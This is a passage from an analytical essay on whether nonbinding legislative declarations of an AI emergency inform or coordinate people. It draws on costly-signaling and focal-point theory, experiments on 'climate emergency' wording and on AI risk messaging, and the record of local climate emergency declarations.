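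Any requirement between one and two units would sort the workers in this way. If it were lower, everyone would meet it, and if it were higher, nobody would. The education is informative because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it were equally expensive for both, it would not separate them.

By the same logic, a declaration shows that legislators are sincere if it involves a sacrifice that people who believe in the danger find easier to accept. Suppose a council turns down a data center that would bring in tax revenue. A member who thinks superintelligence could kill her constituents believes she is giving up less than a colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary. Listening to a speech requires no sacrifice from either of them, so it doesn't show who is sincere.

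Spence noted that these costs take the place of a reputation for reliability, which prominent people can acquire but most job seekers can't. People can judge Sanders by his record because he speaks often, but a council member in a mid-sized city is nearly unknown elsewhere, so outsiders have to judge her by what she was willing to risk.

An opponent can use a member's recorded vote against them in the next election. Members who doubt the danger and fear the industry have a reason to vote no, so a yes vote is informative. But if constituents don't care how members vote, as was probably the case in Bloomington, recording the vote adds little information.

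Votes can also pool what members know. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) argued that citizens may reasonably change their beliefs because of what a legislature decides, even if no single legislator is better informed than they are. Under the jury theorem, if nine people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 73% of the time. With 101 people, the figure is about 98%.

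Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Bloomington's nine members had read the same preamble and heard the same sponsor, so their votes were weaker evidence than nine separate opinions would have been. An article on criminal trials, quoted in *Informative jury disagreement* (2025), argues that a split guilty verdict can be better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one. Dissent shows that the jurors were not just following each other. A 6–3 vote after a real argument might likewise have given outsiders better evidence of the danger than the 9–0 vote did, though weaker evidence of political support.

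A sponsor from the other party is informative partly because listeners already have expectations about that party. Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. A legislator's party is close to an index, since few members switch. In the basic case of the example above, a declaration raises belief from 20% to 31% if everyone knows the speaker is careless, and to 69% if everyone knows the speaker is careful. A Republican who normally opposes regulating business probably resembles the careful speaker, at least on this subject.

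The sponsor may also have to disappoint old allies. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) argues that a symbolic act can be credible because two audiences see it, and an act that shows one audience the politician is on its side sends the other a different message. A Republican who signs an AI declaration can't easily tell the industry that it was only a gesture without the declaration's supporters hearing about it. This weakens as restrictions on AI become popular with Republican voters, because the sponsor then gives up less by signing.

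A promised deadline works because the speaker can be embarrassed later for missing it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment credible. They can sink costs by spending money at once on something such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political damage they will suffer at home if they don't follow through. Fearon's earlier paper, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models international crises in which audience costs rise as a public confrontation goes on, making it increasingly hard to back down.

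A legislature would sink costs by paying for an AI incident office on the day it declared an emergency. It would tie its hands by promising a vote on binding rules by a certain date, because everyone could see whether it kept its word. Sanders's plan to reintroduce his bill is a promise of this kind, but he can keep it on his own while giving up almost nothing, so keeping it would not show much. A committee chair who promised a vote by June would risk more.

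How much audience costs matter in practice is disputed, since voters may care more about whether a policy is good than whether a politician kept a promise. There is some experimental evidence that costs make signals more credible. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested sunk costs, tied hands, installment costs and reducible costs, and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when they were low. Small political risks may therefore do little to make a declaration more believable.

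### Declarations that coordinate people

A declaration can also change what people do by changing what they expect from each other, even if it doesn't change what they believe about AI. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, gave the example of drivers who have no convention about which side of the road to use. If the government announces "Drive on the right", people may do so even without a penalty for driving on the left, because each expects the others to obey and nobody wants a collision. The announcement creates a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect one another to choose it.

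*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) tested this with a game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Players tended to reach the outcome that a message highlighted, even when they could see that a random mechanical process had chosen the message. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than a randomly chosen one only if the experimenters had selected that participant on merit.

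McAdams wrote that a reputation for accurate prediction would help a speaker create a focal point but is not required. A legislature that had raised a false alarm could therefore still coordinate people with a later declaration. A declaration that nobody acted on might damage that ability, since people would then expect one another to ignore the next one too.

"This is an emergency" doesn't specify an action, as "drive on the right" does. Senators who agree that there is an emergency could still disagree about whether to pause AI development, license it or create a shutdown power, though Sanders did point to a bill.

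Legislators often face what game theorists call a stag hunt. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Both would prefer to catch the stag, but a hunter should go after it only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will too.

Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat chamber would support a strict limit on AI development if they were confident it would pass. None wants to anger the industry for a bill that fails, and each believes that only 30 colleagues are worried, so the bill stalls. A recorded vote with 60 members in favor of a nonbinding declaration would show them that they have a majority. The limit might then pass even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. This is the best theoretical argument for an early declaration, but it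 applies only to votes, not to one senator's speech.

Farrell and Rabin credited the game theorist Robert Aumann with an objection. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still gains if the other goes after the stag, because she gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt the stag either way, so Aumann concluded that the other hunter should disregard the promise. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of this argument but suspected that talking would still help a good deal. Similarly, some of the 60 might sign a nonbinding declaration in the hope that others would confront the industry for them. A vote can also expose a lack of support, as it would have if Rollo had forced one in 2023, when he was short of a majority.

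Talk is much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party prefers not to cooperate whatever the others do. If each AI company gains by continuing to build more powerful systems, whether or not its rivals stop, calling the situation an emergency doesn't give any of them a reason to pause. Sanders's letter in August asked three companies to pause voluntarily. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, he needs a binding rule, and a declaration could help only by making it easier for legislators to pass one.

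Theory can therefore show when a declaration informs people, coordinates them or loses its force, but not how large these effects are. The fall from 43% to 34% is based on invented rates, and its importance depends on how sure people must be before they act. If they act when they are 40% sure, the false alarm would stop them from responding to the second declaration. If they need to be only 30% sure, they would act on both declarations, and if they need to be 50% sure, they would act on neither. Measured reactions to repeated hazard warnings can narrow the range of plausible effects.

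## Experiments on emergency wording and token measures

Supporters of a declaration expect the word "emergency" to make people more worried about AI and more willing to restrict it. Researchers have tested a similar idea for climate change by giving people texts or questions that differ only in the term for the problem. They assigned the versions at random, so any difference in answers beyond chance must come from the term. The stronger terms hardly changed anyone's opinion. Experiments with messages about AI suggest that people respond much more to what a text says about the danger than to how it is phrased.

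### "Emergency" in climate news

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, had people read invented tweets that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The tweets appeared to come from the Associated Press and described harm such as wildfires, responses such as states' climate plans, or both. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reported that the choice of term had no effect on readers' fear or hope, their support for climate policies, their intention to take political action, or their belief that people acting together could make a difference.

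The experiment had 2,333 participants, according to the New Statesman (2021), so nearly 800 people probably saw each term. With groups of that size, a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly would usually show a difference of seven percentage points but would often miss one of three or four. The result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

The subject of the tweets mattered more than the term. Compared with readers of tweets about responses, readers of tweets about harm were more afraid, less hopeful and less confident that collective action would work. A critic quoted by the New Statesman worried that crisis messaging might keep an issue in people's minds while making them feel powerless. Feldman and Hart's results suggest that this feeling comes from descriptions of damage, not from the word "crisis". Sanders's speech contained many such descriptions and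 did not ask the public to do anything in particular, so it might have left some listeners more frightened without making them more active.

The word's one measurable drawback was that readers found the news slightly less credible and less newsworthy when it said "climate emergency" instead of "climate change". Unlike the damage from a false alarm, this effect appeared at once, before anyone could know whether the warning was justified. But the readers were judging a news agency, which people expect to sound neutral. People may be more tolerant of strong language from a senator, or may already discount it.

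### Too familiar, or not familiar enough?

Feldman told the environmental news site Grist that the result had surprised the researchers. One possible reason was that the stronger terms had become common. By one count, "climate emergency" appeared 76 times as often in 2021 as in 2018. "It could just be that people aren't noticing it, right?" Feldman said. If so, the phrase lost its force within about three years, though hardly anyone had decided the climate warnings were false.

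For *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* (2024), Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to answer questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". Grist reported that about 70% were concerned about "climate change" and "global warming", compared with 65% for "crisis" and "emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The researchers found no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent than the older terms. The choice of term had less effect on people's willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat.

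Bruine de Bruin and colleagues attributed the lower concern mainly to unfamiliarity. People who did not recognize a term were generally less likely to express concern or support policies, and only a third of participants had heard of "climate justice". In The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), two of the researchers advised using familiar terms and avoiding "overheated language".

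If strong words work only while they are new, the first AI declaration would make a later one somewhat less effective. If people respond better to terms they know, early declarations might help the later one by getting the public used to the idea of an AI emergency. The evidence for familiarity is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because the researchers did not control which terms people already knew. Someone who has never heard of "climate justice" probably also follows climate news less closely and may care less about the issue for that reason. The evidence for lost novelty is weaker still, since Feldman offered it only as a guess about why an effect was missing.

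### The same result in other countries

*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested ten terms, including "climate emergency" and "global boiling", in one experiment across 63 countries and another in the United States, with at least 6,132 participants in total. In the first experiment, 74% of participants were willing to take climate action, and in the second, 57% were. The term used made no difference in either. *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action* (Young, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, the term also had no effect on people's concern or their support for policies such as carbon taxes.

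There is weak evidence of a backlash within particular groups. Hung and Bayrak (2020), in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, surveyed 1,892 people in Taiwan by telephone, half of whom heard "climate change" and half "climate crisis". The two halves gave statistically indistinguishable answers to all 13 questions. They then divided the sample by gender, age, education and outlook on life, and found, for example, that men who heard "climate crisis" reported discussing it with friends less often than men who heard "climate change". Women who heard "crisis" were slightly more willing to reduce their own impact.

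These divisions produced ten subgroups and so 130 comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce six or seven significant differences, and Hung and Bayrak reported eight. Five of the eight concerned how often people talked about the subject or looked for information on it. A word in a survey question can't change how often someone has already done either, so these participants may have taken "climate crisis" to mean something narrower than "climate change".

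A nonbinding declaration changes the wording and also tells people that a body with some authority considers the situation an emergency. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) comes closer to testing the effect of that message. The researchers divided 10,527 people into three groups. One read an unrelated control message, another read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and the third read the same statement and a second one, that 88% of the experts agree that climate change is a crisis.

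The basic message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by almost half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. It raised their worry by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation and had no clear effect on their support for public action. Adding that experts see a crisis did not increase worry, support or even people's own belief that there is a crisis. The estimated extra effect on support was zero, and the likely range excluded a gain of more than about two percentage points on a question where people are evenly split.

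One reason may be that participants already knew most of what the extra sentence told them. Before reading anything, their average guess was that 84% of the experts considered climate change a crisis, close to the true figure of 88%. They underestimated expert agreement on the cause of climate change by 12 points, so the basic message had more to correct. An AI declaration could therefore change more minds if the public doesn't yet know how worried many AI researchers are. Sanders may have had this in mind when he urged senators to take the researchers' alarm seriously, but people can share that information without using the word "emergency".

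The messages did not provoke people on the political right, who corrected their estimates more than others did because they had started further from the truth. But the messages cited scientists, and people can respond differently to the same information depending on the party of the politician who presents it.

*Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* (2021), a short literature review, by contrast judged "climate emergency" the most effective of several alarming terms and linked it with innovative policy. Much of its evidence comes from governments that adopted the phrase and then consulted citizens or changed their plans, which they might have done anyway. Random assignment avoids that problem, but the experiments measured only what readers thought and intended, so they can't rule out that the phrase is useful inside a government. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate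 Communications* (2025) similarly argued that the choice of term matters even if it doesn't inspire people to act.

### What changes minds about AI

Views about AI may be easier to change than views about climate change, which has been in the news for decades and which most people have an opinion about. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested both the wording and the content of texts about AI on 815 Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

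Most participants read neutral articles about language models or systems that recommend films and products. Half of these articles described AI in human terms, for example by discussing how models "think", and half used more mechanical language. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence against a meaningful effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. The outcomes included fear of losing control of AI, expectations about jobs and confidence in safety testing.

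Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The researchers calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the answers about testing were 37 times more probable (these ratios are called Bayes factors).

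These numbers measure only how sure we can be that the answers changed, not the size or cause of the change. Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers' answers before and after the reading, without a control group that read something else, so some of the change could have come from spending half an hour thinking about AI. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions happened to produce more doubtful answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

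The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the danger most likely to prompt a serious later declaration. The survey had no question about whether participants wanted AI regulated, so it can't show whether a gloomier view of AI would lead them to support a law.

Longer discussions may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

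The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group. Many attendees may have returned to their old estimates within a week. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits the 27-country experiment, in which the messages had more effect on people less familiar with them. If the same is true of declarations, the first would inform more people than the fifth. A Senate hearing in which witnesses disagree at length might inform people better than either.

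*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who encountered existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This contradicts some critics' fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI is already causing. The result doesn't settle whether one subject displaces the other in a legislature, where time for hearings is limited.

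### Jobs, children and extinction

People can find a message about extinction believable and still not act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would most likely make them sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

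Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which could matter for building a coalition across parties.

This method ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. They might all have moved many people, or very few. Participants only chose between messages, and nobody checked whether they later signed or wrote anything. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public on AI and recommend a strategy based on their findings, so a repeat of the test by researchers with less at stake would be useful.

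If the ranking is right, Sanders chose well for a 2026 audience by speaking about jobs and children before he spoke about AI escaping human control. A declaration devoted to loss of control would probably attract fewer people now, but it would prepare them better for a later emergency over an escaped system.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and other prominent warnings, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. The statement resembled a nonbinding declaration in that well-known people warned of a grave danger but could not compel anyone to act. The lack of a visible rise in searches afterward is evidence against the idea that a declaration alone would make the public look for remedies. But this is a comparison over time, not an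 experiment, and it would miss any effect the statement had on officials.

### Would a declaration take the place of a law?

If the objection about performative compliance is right, people who hear that a legislature has declared an emergency will want a binding law less than they otherwise would. An experiment that changes only the name of a problem can't test this, because participants also need to hear that someone has responded to it.

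A declaration could reduce support for a law in at least two ways. People might think it has legal force and conclude that the government is already dealing with the danger. This would be an understandable mistake in the United States, where a president's emergency declaration activates legal powers. Or people might understand that it is symbolic but stop pressing for more because they are relieved that politicians are taking the problem seriously. Telling people that the declaration created no powers should remove the first effect but might not remove the second.

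Researchers could test whether misunderstanding or relief lowers support by randomly assigning people to three groups. All three would read about the danger from AI, two would also read that Congress had declared an emergency, and one of those two would be told that the declaration had no legal force. Everyone would then say whether they supported a shutdown power like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. If support were lower than in the group that read only about the danger, but only among people who read about the declaration without being told it had no legal force, misunderstanding would be the likely cause. If support were lower by the same amount in both declaration groups, relief would be more plausible. If it were higher in both, the declaration would be working as its supporters hope.

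Such an experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%. That is roughly twice as many as probably saw each term in Feldman and Hart's experiment. But a change of that size could matter. Suppose 60% of the public supports a law, and a declaration persuades another 2% of the public but also convinces one in twenty existing supporters that enough has been done, so they stop supporting the law. Support would fall to 59%, even though the declaration had made more people worried.

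The climate experiments offer only hints about how likely this is. Feldman and Hart's readers reacted more calmly to tweets about responses to climate change, which could be the beginning of complacency. But they were also more confident that collective action could work, and that confidence may make people more willing to demand it. In the 27-country experiment, people who read that experts see a crisis were no less supportive of public action, so an authoritative acknowledgement did not seem to satisfy them. An acknowledgement from a legislature may reassure people more, however, because a legislature, unlike scientists, can pass laws.

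The risk that a gesture will reduce support for binding rules probably depends on how much it looks like a solution. A task force or a voluntary safety plan gives people more reason than a speech does to think that someone is handling the problem. Sanders told his audience that Congress still had to pass a law, so they were unlikely to mistake his speech for a solution. The risk would be greater if a legislature declared an emergency and announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies on the same day.

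### One reading compared with months of repetition

Participants in the wording experiments read a term in a few tweets or survey questions and gave their opinions almost immediately. People could hear about a real declaration many times over several months, from politicians they trust and from ones they dislike. Feldman and Hart acknowledged that long exposure to "emergency" and "crisis" might build support for action or make some audiences disengage. The 27-country study cites earlier research in which messages about scientific agreement still affected people's estimates days or weeks later. According to the study, each repetition should add less, except where people also hear opponents disputing the message. An AI declaration would meet such opposition, so repeating it may be more useful than the short experiments suggest.

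None of these experiments gave participants one warning, let it appear to fail and then gave them another, so they can't show how much people would discount the second. They can show that the word "emergency" adds little to a first warning, or makes its source seem slightly less credible. The finding that it adds little means that supporters of a declaration can't count on the word to raise concern, and that critics who say early declarations waste its persuasive force have to show that it had much to begin with.

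The experiments also questioned members of the public, whereas many of the hopes for a declaration concern legislators. A senator deciding whether to support a shutdown power will think about colleagues, donors and the next election, and already has staff to explain the danger. Bruine de Bruin told Grist that people who care about climate change may fail to act because they feel alone in their concern. Legislators can feel alone in the same way, and a recorded vote could ease that whether or not the resolution contains the word "emergency".

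## What governments did after declaring a climate emergency

The wording experiments measured what people thought soon after reading a text. Climate emergency declarations let us see what legislatures did over the following years. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, Australia, made the first one in December 2016. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) reports that the number of local governments with a declaration rose from 26 at the end of 2018 to 919 a year later. By November 2024, ICLEI Oceania (2024), the regional branch of a network of local governments, counted 2,364 jurisdictions with declarations in 40 countries. Almost none of these declarations gave anyone new powers, so their aftermath is relevant to both performative compliance and coalition building.

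In 2021 James Patterson and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of emergency language about the environment and found that experts disagreed about whether it helps. According to the University of Sussex's *Experts split over effectiveness of climate emergency declarations* (2021), declarations can focus public attention, encourage activists and give new groups, such as the school strikers, a platform. It said they can also exhaust or frighten people into doing nothing, polarize opinion in a way that helps opponents, and push governments toward quick fixes. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* added that competing crises may divide the public's attention. Much of this concerns emergency language in general, including cases where governments gained real powers. The finding most relevant to nonbinding declarations is that few of the roughly 1,500 made by 2019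 came with new plans, targets, administrative bodies or money.

### What the declarations promised

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues classified the reasons and intended outcomes given in 300 local declarations from 24 countries. Only 26 set a specific target for the city, 57 promised some kind of planning, and 25 created a committee or other body. Ten provided for funding, counting those that asked another level of government to pay. Another 52 had no identifiable aim. Officials in the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen suggested that making the declaration "would not hurt".

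British declarations promised much more. *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation* (Harvey-Scholes, 2019) examined 237 of them and found that 67% set a deadline for cutting emissions, usually to zero by 2030, and 89% ordered a plan or report on what to do.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues did not count a city as having its own target if it only endorsed a national one. They also included every declaration from countries that had few, whereas Harvey-Scholes studied a single country where councils copied from one another. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations*, found the motions in London so alike that the councils may have used a template. If so, what a declaration commits a council to depends largely on who wrote the template. Bloomington's AI resolution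 would be a weak template because it sets no deadline.

Harvey-Scholes also noted that nearly all the British councils with a deadline were setting one for the first time. This is some of the best evidence that declarations had an effect, since British law did not require such targets and few councils had adopted them before. But the councils were also responding to an October 2018 United Nations climate report and a wave of protests, either of which might have led them to set targets without a declaration.

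Both studies examined what councils said they would do. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues concluded that most cities had not gone much beyond their existing plans, but acknowledged having no evidence about later changes. Many of the declarations were less than a year old when the researchers collected them.

### Whether the plans appeared

A study published in May 2025 followed councils for longer. It covered all 39 local governments in the Australian state of Victoria, out of 79, that had declared a climate emergency between 2016 and 2022. *Beyond the words*, a summary on the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration, reports that 34 of the 39 went on to write dedicated climate plans. Of the 38 plans the researchers analyzed, 30 mentioned all five elements they thought a transformative plan needed. Most plans concentrated on cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate, and often covered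 other elements, such as Indigenous knowledge and fairness, only briefly.

The Victorian results count against the critics' simplest argument, that a council declares an emergency and then forgets about it. But the researchers did not measure emissions or examine the 40 councils that had made no declaration, some of which may have written equally good plans. All but one of the 39 also belonged to regional climate alliances, which help councils with this kind of work.

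England's record looks worse. *Party politics and the effectiveness of local climate change policy frameworks* (Clegg, 2023) used a civil society group's June 2021 scores for councils' published climate plans. The average across 293 councils was 37 out of 100, and 57 scored zero because they had no plan. Clegg described emergency declarations as nearly universal among British councils, which would mean that dozens had declared an emergency without producing a plan. However, Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action*, from about the same time, reported that three-quarters of councils had declared one. If that was true of Clegg's 293, about 73 had not declared an emergency, and they could in principle include all 57 that lacked a plan.

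Counting plans probably overstates how much the councils did, because a council can adopt a plan just for show. One person Howarth and colleagues interviewed complained that consultants were earning large sums by repeatedly selling councils the same plan. An environmental law charity found that many councils had no clear milestones for reducing emissions and no way of monitoring progress, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*. The charity feared that the declarations could become "worthless political statements".

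### Why councils that declared look better

If places that declared a climate emergency did more than places that did not, the difference may not be due to the declaration, because the governments most willing to declare an emergency were often doing more already.

In a hypothetical group of 100 councils, half are committed to climate action and half are reluctant. Over three years, the committed councils cut local emissions by 10% and the reluctant ones by 4%, whether or not they declare an emergency. If 40 of the committed councils and 10 of the reluctant ones declare, emissions fall by an average of 8.8% in the places that declared and 5.2% in the others. The difference of 3.6 percentage points would look like an effect of the declarations, but it arises because more of the committed councils declared.

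Carbon Copy, a British climate charity, published figures that show a similar pattern. Emissions per person fell by 9.3% between 2017 and 2019 in areas where the council was aiming for net zero by 2030, compared with 5.9% where the target was 2050. Only 26 local governments worldwide had declared an emergency by the end of 2018, so most of that period came before the declarations and their accompanying targets. The more ambitious councils were mostly in places where emissions were already falling faster. Carbon Copy's co-founder acknowledged that the figures could not prove cause and effect.

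Councils' own explanations support this. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues found that 24% of the declarations cited a history of environmental commitment, while only 9% cited climate damage the area had already suffered. *Australian local governments and climate emergency declarations* (Chou, 2021) described the Australian councils as reaffirming a leadership role they had long held. Clegg found that English councils where the Green Party had held a seat at any time between 2006 and 2017 scored about eight points higher than others, and that councils in richer areas also scored higher. Those differences existed before the declarations, though they account for only a small part of the variation in scores.

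Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. In the example above, if the committed councils had also cut emissions by 10% in the three years before the declarations, the gap between the two groups would have been 3.6 points both before and after. Researchers using this method would correctly conclude that the declarations had no effect. The results could still be misleading if councils tend to declare an emergency just as local support for climate action is growing, for instance after an election.

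Maennig and Rohde, in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior*, applied this method to German districts from 2015 to 2023. They found no significant difference in the market share of electric cars between districts with and without a declaration. A district government has little control over which cars people buy, so this is almost no evidence of whether the governments themselves took the emergency seriously. It is more relevant to the hope that declarations rouse the public, because people in districts with a declaration did not noticeably change how they made an expensive decision. Researchers do not appear to have made the same comparison for emissions, council budgets or planning decisions, which would better test for performative compliance.

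### Canada's motion and the pipeline

The critics' favorite example is Canada, where the House of Commons passed a nonbinding motion in 2019 calling climate change an emergency, and Justin Trudeau's government approved a controversial pipeline expansion the next day. *Enough Symbolism, We Need Real Climate Action* (2021), an article from CHRGJ, a human rights center at New York University, used the episode to argue that declarations "provide cover" for politicians who want to look like climate leaders without doing what leadership requires.

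The episode shows that a declaration did not stop a government from doing something that supporters of the declaration might have expected an emergency to rule out. It is much weaker evidence that the declaration did harm. Governments take months or years to prepare a pipeline decision, so a motion passed the day before is very unlikely to have caused the approval. Critics have to argue instead that the motion made the approval politically easier for Trudeau by reassuring voters who would otherwise have been angrier. That may be true, but the two events were so close together that even a good opinion poll could hardly have separated their effects.

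The motion may equally have made the approval more embarrassing. Beyond the familiar complaint that the government claimed to care about the climate while approving a pipeline, opponents could now point out that it had declared an emergency only the day before. In the debate, opposition members had already used the word "emergency" against the government, asking why something so urgent had taken a month to reach the agenda (Stacey, 2022, *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations*).

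A smaller case in London comes closer to supporting the critics. In July 2019, two months after the UK Parliament declared a climate emergency, members of Barnet's council proposed that it do the same. Howarth and colleagues report that one councillor considered Parliament's declaration sufficient, and Barnet never made its own. By the end of 2020 it still had no date for reaching net zero. The councillor did use an earlier nonbinding declaration as a reason for inaction, but only against making another declaration, and members who opposed the proposal could easily have found a different reason.

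### New staff, plans and targets

Other governments followed their declarations with measures that cost money or changed how officials worked. Hoboken, New Jersey, declared an emergency in 2018, which led the city to write a climate plan and measure its emissions, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive. New Zealand's prime minister chaired a new group of ministers on climate change. Mornington Peninsula, a council southeast of Melbourne, spent about 11.7 million Australian dollars on its climate programs over three years, including wages, as Climate Emergency Declaration reported in *UK: Political party ‘declares war’ on climate emergency declarations*. Vancouver's declaration required city staff to draw up a carbon budget, which limits the total the city may emit.

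It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Stacey examined declarations by 16 national, regional and city governments in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and found it difficult to identify what difference they had made. Most of the governments issued no separate plan for the emergency. Many added references to it to plans that were already under way, and several later adopted climate measures without mentioning it. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that a declaration will secure political approval for later action in advance.

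Vancouver's declaration is a better example for supporters than Scotland's because it included the instruction to prepare a carbon budget, whereas Scotland's tougher target came after Nicola Sturgeon's speech. But a council willing to vote for that instruction could have passed it under another title. Bromley, a London borough, set a net-zero target without declaring an emergency. Its leaders said there was a climate emergency whether or not they declared one. Bromley's target date was 2029, a year earlier than in most of the boroughs that did declare. That does not prove Bromley was more ambitious, because some councils' targets cover only their own buildings and vehicles while others cover everyone in the area.

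The clearest case of a government separating the word "emergency" from its climate policy is Port Macquarie-Hastings, a council in New South Wales. It declared a climate emergency in March 2021 and revoked the declaration by seven votes to two in February 2022, after local elections. The council deleted "emergency" from its climate policy but kept the policy, and said its work on emissions would continue. If that work did continue, the declaration was no longer necessary to the policy by then, though it may have helped start it.

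*Crisis as catalyst* (2025) argues that researchers judging declarations should look at whether policies advance and also at more diffuse effects on how city governments work. This is reasonable, since a declaration might, for example, give a junior climate official better access to the finance department, which no list of targets would record. But supporters who rely on such effects should say in advance how to detect them. Otherwise, the claim that declarations work is almost impossible to refute.

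### How broad the coalitions were

In London, 28 of the 32 boroughs declared an emergency within about a year. Howarth and colleagues interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners and identified four ways the declarations came about. Some boroughs followed London's mayor, who had already declared an emergency, or their national party. Some councils run by opposition parties wanted to draw attention to the failings of the Conservative national government. Campaigners and school strikers also pressed councils to declare, which was the explanation interviewees gave most often. Finally, some boroughs copied their neighbors. One interviewee described "a bit of a copycat thing" and doubted that councils had thought much about their deadlines.

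How a council came to declare an emergency affects how much the declaration shows about its commitment. A council that declares under pressure from a packed public gallery has learned that some of its voters care, while one that follows a neighbouring borough may have learned only that not declaring would look bad.

All 21 Labour boroughs and all three Liberal Democrat boroughs declared an emergency, but only four of the eight Conservative ones did. Supporters can fairly call this coalition broad because it included half of the Conservative councils, but critics can reply that every borough that stayed out was Conservative. The word itself was an obstacle for some Conservative councils. A campaigner told Howarth and colleagues that these councils accepted that they had to do something about climate change but found "emergency" "a bit hyperbolic".

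Some councils later revoked their declarations. Mornington Peninsula's council declared an emergency unanimously in 2019 and revoked it by six votes to five in April 2025. The deputy mayor said the decision was about value for money and did not deny climate change. Supporters of the revocation cited an urban forest plan that had cost 534,000 dollars without a tree being planted. In England, Durham's council revoked its 2019 declaration in July 2025, after the right-wing party Reform UK had won control, and Kent's did the same in September. One of Durham's Reform councillors called the declaration "expensive virtue-signalling tripe". Durham's council then declared a "social care emergency" in its place, so the new majority objected more to the subject of the old declaration than to declaring emergencies.

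These cases suggest that a unanimous vote is a poor guide to how long agreement will last. Mornington Peninsula's coalition split over money years after the vote, and Bloomington's AI coalition has not yet had to fund anything. But these are a handful of cases among the more than 600 British councils with declarations, and a new majority can also repeal binding policies.

The councils also hoped to form a coalition with national governments, or at least to put pressure on them. In Harvey-Scholes's sample, 57% wrote to the government to ask for action, mostly more powers and resources. The results seem modest. Several of Howarth and colleagues' interviewees said that councils still lacked the powers and money to meet their targets. Sydney used its declaration to call for a federal authority to help workers leave the fossil fuel industry, but according to Stacey, the Australian government had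 not responded by 2022.

### What councils can do about AI

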